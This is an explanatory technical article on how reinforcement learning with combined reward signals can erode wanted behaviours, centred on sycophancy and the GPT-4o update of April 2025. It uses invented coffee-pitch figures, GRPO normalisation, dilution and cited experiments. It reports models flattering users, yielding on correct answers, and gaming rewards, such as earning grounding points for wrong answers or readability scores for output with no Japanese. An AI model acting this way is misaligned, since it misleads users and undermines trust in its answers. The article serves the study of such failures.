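# Behaviours lost in reinforcement learning because the reward underweights them: the case of sycophancy and personalisation

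## How a chat model is trained, from examples to rewards

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with and flatter users who needed correcting. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the shift to several changes that together weakened a reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

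OpenAI had not intended that result. Developers train a chat model on ordinary text, then on example answers, and then on rewards. How the model can lose a behaviour they wanted to keep depends on this process.

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes an answer one token at a time, drawing each from these probabilities, so it defines a probability distribution over whole answers to any given prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, and every stage of training changes it.

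We can follow one prompt through the stages of training. A user is starting a coffee subscription and wants help with her pitch to investors. She expects 500 sign-ups in January and, since "people don't cancel subscriptions", she counts on 500 paying customers in December. A good answer helps with the pitch and includes a correction, telling her that some customers will cancel and the December figure will be too high. The easier answer polishes the prose and leaves the number unchanged.

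### Pretraining and example answers

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then continued with state governors, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Given the coffee pitch, such a model might continue writing the pitch. Its training text presumably included plenty about cancellation rates, along with both blunt and warm forum replies to optimistic founders, so it has the knowledge to correct the pitch but no settled habit of using it.

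Base models also lean somewhat towards the user. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved copies of a model at one moment of its training) from five families of open models on multiple-choice questions. They placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured how far the model's probabilities moved. Every base model moved towards the named option, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who usually gets such things wrong. But when the user objected after the model had answered, saying only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their correct answers.

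In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. The model still learns to predict the next token, but it is trained only on the tokens of the answer. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 recipe, used about 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open 2024 recipe, used about a million, most of them written by other models.

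In SFT, the model can learn to respond to the coffee pitch the way the example answers respond to users' mistakes, whether they point out faulty premises or open with praise and let the premises pass. The examples present good answers without bad ones for comparison, so nothing in the data marks a smoothly evasive answer as worse.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on successive checkpoints of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On requests for personal advice and similar prompts, the average sycophancy score was between 41% and 53% in the base models and between 74% and 84% after SFT, and later training changed it by less than three points. But when users pushed back on correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, the SFT checkpoints gave way less often than the base models in all three families. Training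 on example answers can evidently increase one kind of sycophancy and reduce another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sizable part of the SFT data in these recipes was written by frontier models that had already been trained on human preferences. Some of the apparent effect of SFT may therefore come from that earlier preference training.

After SFT, the model shows a given behaviour with some probability, whatever its source. Suppose that the fine-tuned model corrects the coffee founder in 40% of the answers it samples (an invented figure, used again below). The rest of training can raise or lower that percentage.

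### Turning comparisons into a score

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each answer. A program can check the answer to a sum, but not whether a reply to a hopeful founder was good, so developers ask people or other models to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and answer together.

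The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An answer's chance of winning a comparison depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a reward has no natural zero, and only score differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

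If raters compare corrections of the coffee pitch with smooth rewrites of it, and 60 in 100 choose the rewrite (again an invented figure), the fitted scores will differ by $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41, in favour of the rewrite. The raters may have liked the tone, missed the false assumption or found the correction clumsy, but the score doesn't show which. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) distinguishes reward models from checkers of mathematical proofs. A checker that favoured agreement over truth would be wrongly specified, but a reward model that favours agreement may be working as intended, since it is meant to reproduce the preferences in the data.

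### Reinforcement learning and its ideal solution

In each round of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a reward function scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Unlike imitation, this can teach the model that the smooth rewrite is worse than the correction, provided the scores rank them that way.

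Chasing the score without limit goes wrong, because the score only approximates what developers want. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters among the results. The usual objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

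Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, most often the SFT model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The first term is the average reward, and the second is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ over the answers that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new policy often gives answers that the starting policy almost never gave. The constant $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, and a larger $\beta$ means a smaller penalty for the same divergence. This is the convention of Shapira and colleagues. Lambert, like much of the literature, multiplies the KL term by $\beta$, so his $\beta$ is the inverse of this one and a large value keeps the policy close to $\pi_0$.

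If training could reach the exact optimum, the new policy would be

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ merely rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$. The derivation takes a few lines. Writing out the KL term merges the objective into one average, $-\tfrac{1}{\beta}$ times the mean of $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_0 e^{\beta r})\big)$. Dividing $\pi_0 e^{\beta r}$ by $Z(x)$ turns it into a proper distribution and adds only a constant that does not depend on $\pi$. What remains is that constant minus $\tfrac{1}{\beta}$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and the new distribution. A divergence cannot fall below zero and reaches zero only when the two coincide, so the best $\pi$ is that distribution.

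Suppose that, for the coffee pitch, every correction earns the same score and every smooth rewrite earns 0.41 more. The odds of a correction, which start at 40 to 60, are then multiplied by $e^{-0.41\beta}$, or about $(2/3)^\beta$. The share of corrections falls from 40% to 31% with $\beta = 1$, to 8% with $\beta = 5$, and to about 1% with $\beta = 10$. Corrections nearly disappear under moderate pressure even though 40% of the raters preferred them. If the raters' split were reversed, the share of corrections would instead rise from 40% to about 84% at $\beta = 5$.

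The starting probability matters too. If $p$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour before reinforcement learning, Shapira and colleagues show that the change in that share contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. If SFT had left the model correcting the founder 99% of the time, the rewards that cut 40% to 8% would have cut 99% only to 93%. An answer whose probability starts at zero stays there, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

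The formula describes an ideal case, so it is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method for this stage, approximate it only when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Real answers also do not fall into two groups with two scores.

In practice, the later stages of training can raise or lower sycophancy. Most of the measurements come from models with open training recipes that use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same KL-penalised objective but trains the policy directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. From SFT to the final model, the rate of abandoning correct answers under pushback fell from 53.4%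 to 42.6% in SmolLM3 and rose from 60.5% to 67.9% in OLMo 3. When Yao and colleagues tested models with their bare objection, DPO reduced capitulation in Tülu 3, but capitulation grew at every stage in OLMo 2.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger effect, with OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubling at the DPO stage and staying high afterwards. To double, that rate must have started below 50%, but Yang and colleagues' figures for OLMo 3 after SFT are all above 60%, so the two groups are measuring different things. It is still unclear which stage contributes most to sycophancy, and there may be no general answer. There is much better evidence that training after SFT can raise or lower the level of sycophancy.

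### Several rewards at once

The process described so far uses one reward and one pass through training. Recipes in 2026 are more complicated. Lambert describes leading models that go through many rounds of training, and others for which developers train separate specialists after a common SFT stage and then distil them into a single model. Developers still mostly begin with imitation, which prepares the model for training with rewards.

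OpenAI and Meta have both described training that combines several reward signals. OpenAI says the things it takes into account include correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its published rules for model behaviour and whether users like the answers, and that the relative weighting of the signals shapes the model's final behaviour. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes three reward models used together: one predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will give an answer a "Love" reaction, another learns helpfulness from expert annotators' comparisons, and the third penalises harmful answers.

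OpenAI's account gives neither its weights nor its formula. The simplest way to combine signals, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, points out, is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_k r_k(x,y).$$

Each $r_i$ is a reward signal and each $w_i$ is its weight. *What Broke & Why* describes a system in which correctness had a weight of 1.00 and the model could earn separate points for good working habits, such as grounding its answers in what its tools returned. It earned the grounding points even when the answer was wrong. If such points are easier to earn than points for correctness, a model can raise its total reward while its answers get worse.

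How much a signal affects the total reward depends on its scale as well as its weight. A signal that ranges from −10 to 10 with a weight of 0.2 can move the total by four points, while one that ranges from 0 to 1 with a weight of 1 can move it by only one. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that signals differ in reliability as well as scale. It also describes Safe RLHF, which does not simply add the signals together but treats safety as a separate cost and balances it against helpfulness through constrained optimisation.

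In the ideal solution, the weighted sum of the signals is in an exponent, so each signal multiplies the odds of a behaviour by its own factor. Suppose an accuracy signal scores corrections of the coffee pitch one point higher than smooth rewrites, and a signal from users' reactions scores them one point lower. With equal weights, the two factors cancel and corrections stay at 40%. With weights of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for reactions, and $\beta = 5$, their share drops to about 20%, even though the accuracy signal still scores them higher.

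## What it means for a reward to underweight a behaviour

The drop in corrections of the coffee pitch under weights of 0.4 and 0.6 is an example of underweighting. Developers underweight a behaviour when they want it but their combined reward counts it for less than they intend, or not at all. The reward gap measures how much the reward favours a behaviour. It is the average reward of answers that show the behaviour minus the average reward of answers to the same prompt that don't. For an underweighted behaviour, the gap is smaller than the developers intended and may be zero or negative.

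A low weight is therefore not necessarily a fault. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write code with a weight of 0.05 for following the required format and 0.60 for passing every test. The low weight on format is reasonable if the format matters little, and is underweighting only if someone was relying on the format.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) divides faulty rewards into three kinds: those that give the right aims the wrong relative importance, those that use the wrong quantities to capture a concept, and those that measure only part of the domain. Its example of the third kind is a city that monitors traffic speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Underweighting mostly belongs to the first kind, but that category includes several faults that need different fixes.

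### Five ways to count a behaviour too little

In the simplest case, no part of the reward scores the behaviour. For example, reasoning models sometimes switch languages mid-answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for language consistency. Consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward did about as well at mathematics and slightly worse at coding, so mixing languages may have helped a little with the tasks that the other rewards scored.

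Sometimes a signal does score the behaviour, but with a small weight. Suppose an accuracy signal scores corrections of the coffee pitch one point higher than rewrites and has a weight of 0.05. If nothing else separates the two kinds of answer and $\beta = 5$, the share of corrections rises from 40% to 46%. With a weight of 0.4, it would rise to 83%. The small weight also means that the gap turns negative if another signal scores rewrites higher by more than 0.05 after weighting.

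The third possibility is dilution, in which developers leave a signal as it was and add others. If the new signals score the behaviour negatively, they reduce its gap. If they are neutral towards it, a plain weighted sum leaves the gap unchanged, and so does the ideal solution. But many recipes require the weights to add up to one, as in the standard formula that *DVAO* (Jiang, Song et al., 2026) starts from. If accuracy is one of two equally important signals, its weight is 0.5. Adding two more equally important signals cuts that weight to 0.25, which halves accuracy's contribution to the gap even though nobody decided that accuracy mattered less.

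A signal can also keep its full weight and still have little effect because its scores barely vary. For example, an accuracy grader might give answers that correct the pitch 7.1 out of 10 and answers that rewrite it 7.0, while a tone grader's scores range from 3 to 9. The accuracy grader ranks the answers correctly, but it adds a difference of only 0.1 points to a total that tone can change by six. Common training algorithms rescale that total, which can shrink the difference further.

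Finally, the reward may count the behaviour properly, but only on prompts that never come up in training. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on competition mathematics. Their reward function gave one point for solving a solvable problem or for answering "I don't know" to an unsolvable one. The ordinary training set contained only solvable problems, so no model earned a point for admitting ignorance. After training, the models answered "I don't know" to between 0% and 2% of a set of unsolvable test problems. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, three of the models gave that answer to between 73% and 90% of the same test problems. The fourth and smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed at 1%.

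### When the reward scores the behaviour negatively

Corrections can also decline because the reward penalises them rather than underweighting them. If raters mostly prefer the smooth rewrite, a reward model fitted to their preferences scores corrections lower, and giving that reward more weight makes corrections disappear faster. When the reward underweights candour, through a small weight or dilution, some signal still scores the wanted answer higher, and giving that signal more weight helps.

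Measuring the gap for each signal separately distinguishes the two cases, because the total can be negative in either. Shapira and colleagues supply a suitable test, which is to sample answers from the starting policy, sort them into those that agree with a user's false belief and those that correct it, and compare the average rewards of the two groups. When optimisation pressure is weak, the sign of the difference shows whether training will move the model towards agreeing or correcting. Under stronger pressure, the averages can mislead, because rare agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh them.

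The mathematics experiment shows that the categories can overlap. The wanted behaviour was admitting ignorance about an unsolvable problem, and training never scored it. Training did score "I don't know" on solvable problems, where it earned nothing and a correct solution earned a point. The models apparently learned from this to avoid saying "I don't know" even when a problem was unsolvable.

### Why the spread of a signal matters

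The ideal solution depends on differences in reward and has no separate place for how much a signal varies. Spread matters because of how algorithms turn rewards into updates. PPO usually trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative, compares answers with each other instead. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers with total rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

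$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards in the group typically lie from their mean, keeps updates a similar size whatever the scale of the rewards.

With several signals, the usual practice is to add them up first and normalise the sum. Let $A_{i,j}$ be the advantage that answer $j$ would get from signal $i$ alone, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of that signal within the group, and $\sigma$ that of the total. Then

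$$A_j = \frac{w_1\sigma_1 A_{1,j} + w_2\sigma_2 A_{2,j} + \dots + w_k\sigma_k A_{k,j}}{\sigma}.$$

A signal's effective weight is its nominal weight times the spread of its scores across the answers the model has just written. That spread may be much narrower than the range of scores the signal could give.

The table shows this calculation for four answers to the coffee pitch, using invented scores and a weight of 1 for both signals. The average tone score is 3 for both corrections and rewrites.

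| Answer | Accuracy | Tone | Advantage from accuracy alone | Advantage from the sum | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful correction | 0.6 | 5 | +1.00 | +1.30 | +2.26 |
| Clumsy correction | 0.6 | 1 | +1.00 | −1.23 | −0.26 |
| Elegant rewrite | 0.5 | 4 | −1.00 | +0.60 | −0.37 |
| Plain rewrite | 0.5 | 2 | −1.00 | −0.66 | −1.63 |

On accuracy alone, the average advantage of a correction exceeds that of a rewrite by 2. When the reward also includes tone, the difference falls to about 0.06, and training pushes the model away from the clumsy correction and towards the elegant rewrite. Over many prompts, the differences in tone would cancel out and leave a weak push towards corrections, but only if tone really is neutral between the two.

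In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this. When the signals are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a signal and the GRPO advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the signal's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the summed reward. They simulated two signals with standard deviations of 1 and 5, for which the formula gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98.

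They also trained three small models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. In the training curves they show, the readability scores consistently had the larger spread. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. One of the trained model's outputs scored 0.99 for readability but contained no Japanese. The other two models also lost accuracy, but the judge preferred their translations at least as often as those of the untrained models.

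The small signal is underweighted when the signals are summed, before the division by $\sigma$. Hu and colleagues point out that every answer in a group has the same denominator, so dividing by it changes the size of the update but keeps the signals' relative weights. The division also makes the problem worse by shrinking the small signal's contribution relative to the KL penalty. In their illustration with three signals, one accounts for 91% of the variance in the denominator. They replace that denominator with one based on correlations, which stops a single signal from setting the step size but leaves the imbalance in the sum.

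### Normalising each signal separately

The obvious fix is to normalise each signal within the group before adding them up. This returns the average difference between corrections and rewrites to 2 (last column of the table). Ichihara and colleagues use this method. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses it too, and adds a second normalisation over the whole batch of prompts.

Liu and colleagues had noticed a related loss of information. Suppose an answer can earn one point for accuracy and one for pleasantness. GRPO gives two answers the same pair of advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so an answer that is both accurate and pleasant is reinforced no more strongly than one that is only pleasant. The signals can also cancel. If two answers in a group of three earn only the accuracy point and the third earns only the pleasantness point, all three totals are equal and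 the model learns nothing from the group. Normalising each signal separately restores the difference in the first case. With equal weights, it does not help groups like the second, although Liu and colleagues say it does. The two signals there are exact opposites, so their formula still gives every answer an advantage of zero.

Separate normalisation does not prevent dilution either. Ichihara and colleagues show that when $K$ uncorrelated signals are normalised separately and weighted equally, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage. A signal's correlation therefore falls from 1 when it is the only one to 0.71 when there are two and 0.5 when there are four, even if the added signals have nothing to do with the behaviour in question.

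It is also unclear whether every signal should have equal spread. Normalisation enlarges random noise in a grader's scores as much as it enlarges a meaningful difference of a tenth of a point. Jiang and colleagues take the opposite view to Ichihara and colleagues and give more weight to signals with more variance, which they treat as more informative. But variance alone doesn't show whether a signal is informative. Ichihara and colleagues built a simple choice task in which the signal with the largest variance was mostly noise, and GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the lower-variance signals.

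The experiments conflict as well. Liu and colleagues report that their method usually beats GRPO when they reward both correct mathematics and short answers. When Jiang and colleagues used the method with a similar pair of rewards, a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 26% to 13%. Training on the sum of the rewards instead raised it to 39%. The two groups used different models and settings, and neither tested conversation. So far, only the algebra supports using separate normalisation to protect candour.

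### When the answers hardly differ

A signal's spread also depends on the model writing the answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the current policy's answers to a prompt. Reward models are usually measured by accuracy, the share of pairs of answers they rank correctly, which ignores the distance between the scores. The paper proves that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if the variance is low. The time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The paper also proves that the same reward model can have a high variance for one language model and a low one for another.

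If an answer either shows a behaviour or lacks it, the signal scores the behaviour $d$ points higher, and a share $p$ of the answers show it, then the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With a difference of one point, the standard deviation is 0.49 when the model corrects the founder 40% of the time and 0.10 when it does so 1% of the time. A signal that would preserve candour well in one model can therefore be weak in a model that learned little candour from its SFT examples.

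In small groups, the accuracy signal may vanish. If a model writes eight answers per prompt and 1% of its answers are corrections, 92% of the groups contain no correction, so the accuracy signal cannot separate the answers. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which one answer in 10,000 succeeds and 98.7% of groups of 128 produce no update. Normalising the signals separately does not help, because a signal with no variance within a group contributes zero advantage under both GRPO and GDPO (*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, 2026).

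The nominal weight of a reward is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two equally weighted rewards of 0 or 1, one for correct answers and one for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. With GRPO, the share of overlong answers on a hard competition benchmark fell from 85.6% to 2.1%, and accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by less than half a percentage point, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. The researchers argue that brevity is much easier to learn than correctness, so the model learns to be brief at almost any weight. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, changing its weight had the expected effects.

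### Three additions that each pass the test

Dilution is the hardest of these faults to notice, because each step towards it can look harmless. The following example uses invented numbers. On one prompt, a model can give a candid answer or an agreeing one. The main reward signal scores the candid answer 0.6 higher. The developers are considering three new signals, perhaps for thumbs-up ratings, warmth and whether the user carries on talking. After weighting, each scores the agreeing answer 0.25 higher. The SFT model agrees 20% of the time, and $\beta = 10$.

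In the ideal solution, the odds of agreeing start at 20 to 80, and training multiplies them by $e^{-10 \times \text{gap}}$, where the gap is the net advantage of candour in the combined reward.

| Signals in use | Net gap for candour | Chance of agreeing after training |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.60 | 0.06% |
| Main signal and one addition | 0.35 | 0.75% |
| Main signal and two additions | 0.10 | 8.4% |
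| Main signal and all three | −0.15 | 53% |

Suppose the developers accept any change that keeps agreement below 5%. They test three new signals separately, each alongside the main one, and the model agrees 0.75% of the time in every test, so all three pass. When they combine all three with the main signal, the model agrees more than half the time, even though the main signal has the same weight as before and still scores the candid answer 0.6 higher.

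Testing each signal separately is misleading because the effects add in log-odds rather than in probability. Each new signal multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. Starting from 0.06%, one signal adds only 0.7 percentage points. All three together multiply the odds by about 1,800 and raise the chance of agreeing to 53%, whereas adding up the three separate results would predict about 2%. This increase can't be attributed to whichever signal was added last, because the three are interchangeable and any two of them leave the gap positive. With two signals added, the chance of agreeing is 8.4%, still well below the SFT model's 20%, so a team that only compared the model before and after reinforcement learning would conclude that training was making it more candid.

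OpenAI describes a process with this weakness. It often tests many small adjustments to training independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch. OpenAI says the changes in the April 2025 update "had looked beneficial individually", but without the gaps and weights, outsiders cannot tell whether the arithmetic was similar.

Under GRPO the change can be even more abrupt. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the algorithm settles on a different solution from the usual ideal one. When there are only two possible answers with fixed rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the rewards and leaves only its sign. With a penalty coefficient of 0.04 (the default the paper cites for a common software library), its formula for large groups puts the chance of agreeing in this example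 below 0.01% for the main signal alone and with one or two additions, but at 99.9% with the third. Real answers differ in many other ways that also affect their scores, which should make the jump less abrupt. But if it is at all sharp, even testing the first two additions together would give no warning of the third's effect.

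## Whether an underweighted behaviour must be lost

In most of the coffee-pitch examples, corrections declined because some signal scored the smooth rewrite higher. It is tempting to claim something broader, that a behaviour will decline whenever the reward fails to count it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. After SFT, the model often shows the behaviour on certain prompts.
2. Reinforcement learning moves probability towards answers with higher rewards.
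3. The reward does not count the behaviour.
4. So after reinforcement learning, the model shows the behaviour less often.

The first three statements can all be true while the fourth is false. Suppose the reward for the coffee pitch depends only on spelling, and corrections are as well spelled as rewrites. Training then makes well-spelled answers of both kinds more likely, but corrections stay at 40%.

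Underweighting can even leave a behaviour more common than before. With a weight of only 0.05, the accuracy signal still raised the share of corrections slightly, though less than a larger weight would have. In the ideal solution, cutting the weight of a signal that adds a fixed bonus to every correction always causes such a shortfall, because each unit of weight multiplies the odds of a correction by the same factor. Erosion, a fall from the starting rate, happens only if the rest of the reward disfavours corrections strongly enough to outweigh the bonus.

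### The missing premise

Shapira and colleagues give the exact condition for a decline. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For the ideal solution $\pi_\beta$, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big].$$

The left side is the change in how often the model shows the behaviour on prompt $x$. The covariance on the right is positive if the starting policy's answers with the behaviour have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than its answers without it, and negative if their average is lower.

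The proof starts from the ideal solution, which multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}/Z$, so the new rate is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Since $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]$, the old rate, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]$, equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, e^{\beta r})/Z$. Because $Z$ is positive, the change has the same sign as the covariance.

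The third premise should therefore be that, among the answers the SFT model writes, those that show the behaviour have a lower average $e^{\beta r}$ than those that don't. With that change, the argument is valid for the ideal solution. Whether the premise holds depends on whether answers with the behaviour tend to have other properties that the reward counts, not on whether the reward was designed to count the behaviour itself.

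The table gives three invented rewards for the coffee pitch. Each awards one point for a single property, regardless of whether the answer corrects the founder. At the start, 40% of answers correct the founder, and $\beta = 5$.

| Property that earns the point | Corrections with the property | Rewrites with the property | Covariance | Corrections after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 25% | 50% | Negative | 25% |
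| Good spelling | 50% | 50% | Zero | 40% |
| Sums that add up | 50% | 25% | Positive | 57% |

All three rewards satisfy the original premises, but only the reward for brevity reduces corrections, because explaining a mistake takes extra words. The reward for sound arithmetic increases corrections, even if developers never ask for candour, because a model that checks its sums is more likely to notice that the December figure is too high.

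The loss under the brevity reward also has a limit. Before training, 10% of all answers are brief corrections and 30% are brief rewrites. Both get the same reward, so corrections remain a quarter of the brief answers however large $\beta$ becomes. The model stops writing long corrections but keeps writing short ones. As $\beta$ grows without limit, a behaviour disappears completely only if no answer that shows it can get the top score.

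The condition concerns the average of $e^{\beta r}$, which can rank behaviours differently from the average reward. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, nine in ten rewrites earn 0.5, and one rewrite in ten is charming enough to earn 2. Rewrites average 0.65, so corrections have the higher average reward. With $\beta = 1$, corrections rise from 40% to 45%. With $\beta = 5$, they fall to 4%, because the few charming rewrites dominate the average of $e^{\beta r}$. A team that tested this reward in a short training run would see corrections become more common, and then lose nearly all of them in a longer run.

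The theorem applies to one prompt at a time. Shapira and colleagues average its result over prompts that contain a false belief, but the average can stay steady while sycophancy rises on some prompts and falls on others. They also tested the predicted direction by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model rewarded agreement more than correction, and fell where it rewarded correction more.

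### When leaving something out is enough

An older theorem reaches the pessimistic conclusion from omission alone, but requires a strong assumption. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an agent a reward that depends on only some of them. Every attribute uses a shared resource, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The paper proves that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource on a rewarded one and get more reward.

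Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four quantities can sum to at most 100. Suppose, using invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, all four quantities reach 5 and the total rises to 20. If the minimum is zero, the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which leaves the designers with a total of 14.1, less than they started with.

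Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the eventual harm can exceed any fixed amount. Roughly, this happens when moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and when at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. The diminishing returns economists usually assume are among the conditions that cause this.

How much of this applies to a chat model depends on whether candour competes with what the reward measures. Candour competes with praise under a strict length limit, since a sentence of correction takes the place of a sentence of praise, but it doesn't compete with good spelling. The resource assumption rules out the spelling and arithmetic cases in the table above because it requires every gain to eventually cause a loss elsewhere.

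Even where there is a trade-off, it may not cause losses early in training. Some of an SFT model's answers are better than others in nearly every respect, so training can at first improve rewarded and unrewarded qualities together. Losses would come later, once these easy improvements had run out. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises completely and is not penalised for moving away from its starting point, whereas chat models are usually trained with a KL penalty and stopped long before the optimum.

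Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that higher reward means higher value for the designer if the agent must leave the attributes omitted from the reward exactly as they were. A KL penalty is a weak substitute for that rule. It penalises any change to the model's answers, wanted or unwanted, and the model can still drop a behaviour if the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

### Reinforcement learning usually forgets less than imitation

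Some experimental evidence also seems to count against the whole worry. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys existing abilities. If reinforcement learning erased whatever its reward omitted, it should cause a great deal of forgetting, but in several recent comparisons it caused much less than SFT.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a larger robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, using a GRPO reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. Because settings such as the learning rate affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning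 the new task and keeping old abilities. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming. As the new skill improved, the GRPO models' scores on these benchmarks barely changed, while the SFT models' scores fell steadily, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

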